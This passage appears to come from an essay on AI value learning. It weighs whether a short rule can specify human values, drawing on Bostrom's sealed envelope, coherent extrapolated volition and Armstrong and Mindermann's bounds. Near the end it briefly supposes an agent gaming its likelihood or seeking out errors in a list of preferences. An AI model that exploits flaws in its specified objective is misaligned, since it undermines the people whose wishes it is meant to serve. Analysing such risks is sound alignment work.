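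$$K(V) \le K(F) + K(D) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something and $c$ is a small constant. The values can be very long and the rule very short if the evidence supplies the rest.

Bostrom illustrates this in *Superintelligence* with a sealed envelope. Someone writes a description of a set of values and seals it inside, and the AI's goal is to realise whatever values are described. The goal can be stated in one sentence even if the description fills a thousand pages. The AI doesn't know at first what these values are, so it acts on its best guesses and has a reason to find out more.

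The envelope example also partly answers Shah. Suppose the AI thinks the paper is equally likely to specify forests or boats, and then learns that its author spent last year building a boat. From what it knows about people, the AI expects this of 20% of those who would ask for boats and 1% of those who would ask for forests. The probability of boats rises to 0.20 / 0.21, or about 95%. The designer didn't have to specify the 20% or the 1%, because the AI estimated them itself, and it could test such estimates by opening enough envelopes. Here the likelihood *is* a fact about the world, because there is a fact about what is written on the paper.

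*Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on value learning, describes an agent with probabilities over possible worlds $w$ and, for each world, over which values are correct there. If the evidence depends only on which world is actual, the likelihood follows:

$$P(e \mid u) = \frac{\sum_w P(e \mid w)\,P(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_w P(u \mid w)\,P(w)}$$

$P(e \mid w)$ and $P(w)$ are ordinary knowledge, which improves as the AI becomes more capable. The designer only has to write $P(u \mid w)$. In the envelope example, this probability is 1 when $u$ matches the values written on the paper in world $w$, and 0 otherwise.

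Human values aren't written down on a piece of paper, so the designer has to say what defines them instead. In one of Christiano's proposals, which the reading guide summarises, researchers collect very detailed data about a real person and define a virtual human as the simplest system that matches the data. The AI's goal is whatever this virtual human would report as his values, given enormous computing power and the ability to copy himself. The AI only has to estimate the result of this procedure, not run it. But the designer has to assume that the virtual human's report is the right standard, and that he would remain recognisably the same person in conditions that the data doesn't cover.

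Some minds would be easier than others to use as the source of an AI's values. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, looks for proposals that may be less than ideal but easier to implement. In the "Hail Mary" approach, our AI adopts the values that AIs elsewhere in the universe have. A commenter on the reading guide explains that this is attractive because a powerful AI could probably state its goals if asked, while a civilisation would struggle to. The rule is easier to write because it refers to something better defined, but the values our AI adopts might be nothing like ours.

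### Does the short rule exist?

Yudkowsky wrote that, as of 2017, others had immediately refuted every formal rule of this kind that anyone had put forward. He mentions one informal candidate, *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This takes one sentence in English, but readers already know what "people" and "want" mean. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could write it as a simple function of the AI's sense data, or of whatever the universe turns out to be made of.

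Even if a short rule exists, people may be unable to find it. There are about $10^{301}$ programs 1,000 bits long, and someone who couldn't recognise the right output would struggle to tell the right program from many wrong ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests that the rule may not be very short either. They argue that a reasonable account of someone's wants and mistakes contains far more information than the person's behaviour does. Write $(p, R)$ for that account and $\pi$ for the behaviour, as before. If a rule $F$ derives the account from behaviour alone, the inequality above becomes

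$$K(F) \ge K(p, R) - K(\pi) - c$$

If a person's behaviour took ten million bits to describe and the reasonable account took twelve million, the rule would need about two million bits. That is shorter than the full account but too long to write on a page. Yudkowsky's rule can be shorter than this because he allows it to use a complete physical description of the universe, including brains. His claim and Armstrong and Mindermann's could therefore both be right, if the missing information is in people's brains and a short program can locate it there.

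### Can cognitive science keep up?

Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, which doesn't require finding the final rule. According to Christiano, Russell accepts that inferring people's goals may be hard in the limit. In 2014 Russell wrote that even fairly unintelligent machines working among people will need some solution to value alignment, for practical reasons. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which researchers treat as part of building a reactor and not as a separate worry. Designers would then have reason to improve their models of people long before machines became very powerful.

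Russell doesn't claim that the models are nearly ready. Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* lists several difficulties Russell sees. People are usually carrying out a plan that is part of a larger one, and most alternatives never occur to them. Shah points out that he isn't considering whether to become a fireman while he writes the summary, so his choice to keep writing is weak evidence about how he would compare the two careers. Russell therefore wants researchers in AI, psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience to work out how preferences lead to behaviour.

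More research could help with nested plans and overlooked options, but it is less clear that it would help with another problem on the list, that a person's experiencing self and remembering self may want different things. Suppose someone rates six days of a holiday at 2 out of 10 and the last day at 9, an average of 3, but remembers the whole holiday as an 8. They rate every day of another holiday at 5 and remember it as a 5. Even if a psychologist could predict all these ratings perfectly, a robot booking the next holiday would still need a way to choose between maximising the daily ratings and maximising the remembered one.

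Russell's strategy also assumes that a better model leads to a better inferred utility function, but the sensitivity theorems guarantee this only under restrictive conditions. And designers would have to notice that their model was no longer good enough before a more capable AI acted on it.

### Four tests

A rule that makes the designer's job easier should be shorter than the values it leads to, and people should be able to check whether it is right. A moderate error in it should do only moderate harm. It should not already contain the values, because then someone would have had to know them to write it. The table applies these four tests to a hand-written utility function, a Boltzmann likelihood and coherent extrapolated volition.

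| Test | Hand-written utility function | Boltzmann likelihood | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the values | No | Yes | In English, but it has no formal version |
| People can check it | Entry by entry, but not its consequences | Its predictions, but not what it counts as a mistake | Hardly |
| Moderate errors do moderate harm | Not under strong optimisation | Depends on the error and the candidates | Unknown |
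| Does not contain the values | No | Mostly passes | Mostly passes |

Even a simple goal needs a long definition when a designer writes it by hand. Petersen asks whether a machine that maximises paperclips should count a staple, a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip in a computer simulation. Petersen also asks whether a clip still counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips. The machine would be considerably less dangerous, Petersen notes, if a paperclip had to have some chance of being useful. A small error in the definition, such as leaving out that condition, could kill everyone.

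The Boltzmann formula fits on one line, but the designer also has to supply the candidate utility functions and the options people choose from. Experimenters can test the formula's predictions by paying people for particular outcomes and counting their choices, but this doesn't show whether the guest who sometimes orders coffee is making a mistake. A wrong temperature usually does little harm. A slightly wrong discount rate can do a lot if almost any reward function is a candidate.

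One way to apply the last test is to use the same rule on people with different values. A hand-written utility function gives the same answer for everyone, while the Boltzmann rule infers that one guest prefers tea and another prefers coffee, so neither preference is built into it. The rule does include a judgement about what counts as a mistake, though, and when applied to the man who smokes after every meal, it implies that he is doing what he wants.

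Coherent extrapolated volition would also give different answers for different people. But the designer has to decide which changes make someone better informed or more like the person they wish to be, and which merely change their mind. The results would also be very hard to check, whereas someone could check what is in a sealed envelope by opening it. Suppose the AI reports that people who knew more would want to abolish music. If everyone objects, it could be because the AI made an error or because people haven't thought about it for long enough.

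Nobody knows how much harm a small error in this rule would do. If the rule mostly worked, the better-informed people it describes might notice a badly worded clause and want the AI to ignore it. But Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists suggests that a small change in what people read could lead to very different values. Christiano, discussing value learners in general, thinks realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, because not wanting to die is such an obvious human preference.

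michaelcohen agrees with Shah that the designer has to choose the likelihood arbitrarily, but isn't convinced that choosing well is prohibitively hard. The agent must be unable to game the likelihood, and by the time it stops learning much, it must already have a pretty good grasp of the true utility function. Shah points out that it needn't be perfect. A household robot that never finds the best cleaning schedule is fine if it cleans fairly regularly. This is a reasonable standard for housework, where a slightly wrong utility function still leads to a clean house. It is less reassuring for an AI that can rearrange everything people care about.

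### Where the tests disagree

A shorter rule can make errors worse. Suppose the hotel's list of 1,000 favourite drinks has a 5% chance of being wrong about each guest, independently. On average 50 guests get the wrong drink, and it is extremely unlikely that 100 do. Now suppose the hotel instead uses a short rule for interpreting what guests say, which has a 5% chance of being wrong about everyone and is otherwise always right. The average is still 50, but one time in twenty all 1,000 guests get the wrong drink. (An agent that can choose which guests to serve might seek out the errors in the list, so a long list is safer only if the agent can't exploit it.)

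The hotel could test the short rule on a few guests whose tastes it knew, but to check the list it would have to ask all 1,000. This test requires another way to find out what people want, however. With coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would rely on the rule precisely because nobody knew what people would want after thinking for longer. People can also check less by reading a short rule when it leaves more to evidence and extrapolation.

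Limiting the harm from errors can also require the designer to specify some of the values directly. Restricting the café learner to small rewards protects it against a slightly wrong discount rate, but the designer has to know beforehand that the true rewards are small. A designer could also forbid an AI to kill anyone, whatever it infers about people's wishes. This would limit the harm from mistakes in the likelihood, but the designer would have written that part of the utility function by hand.
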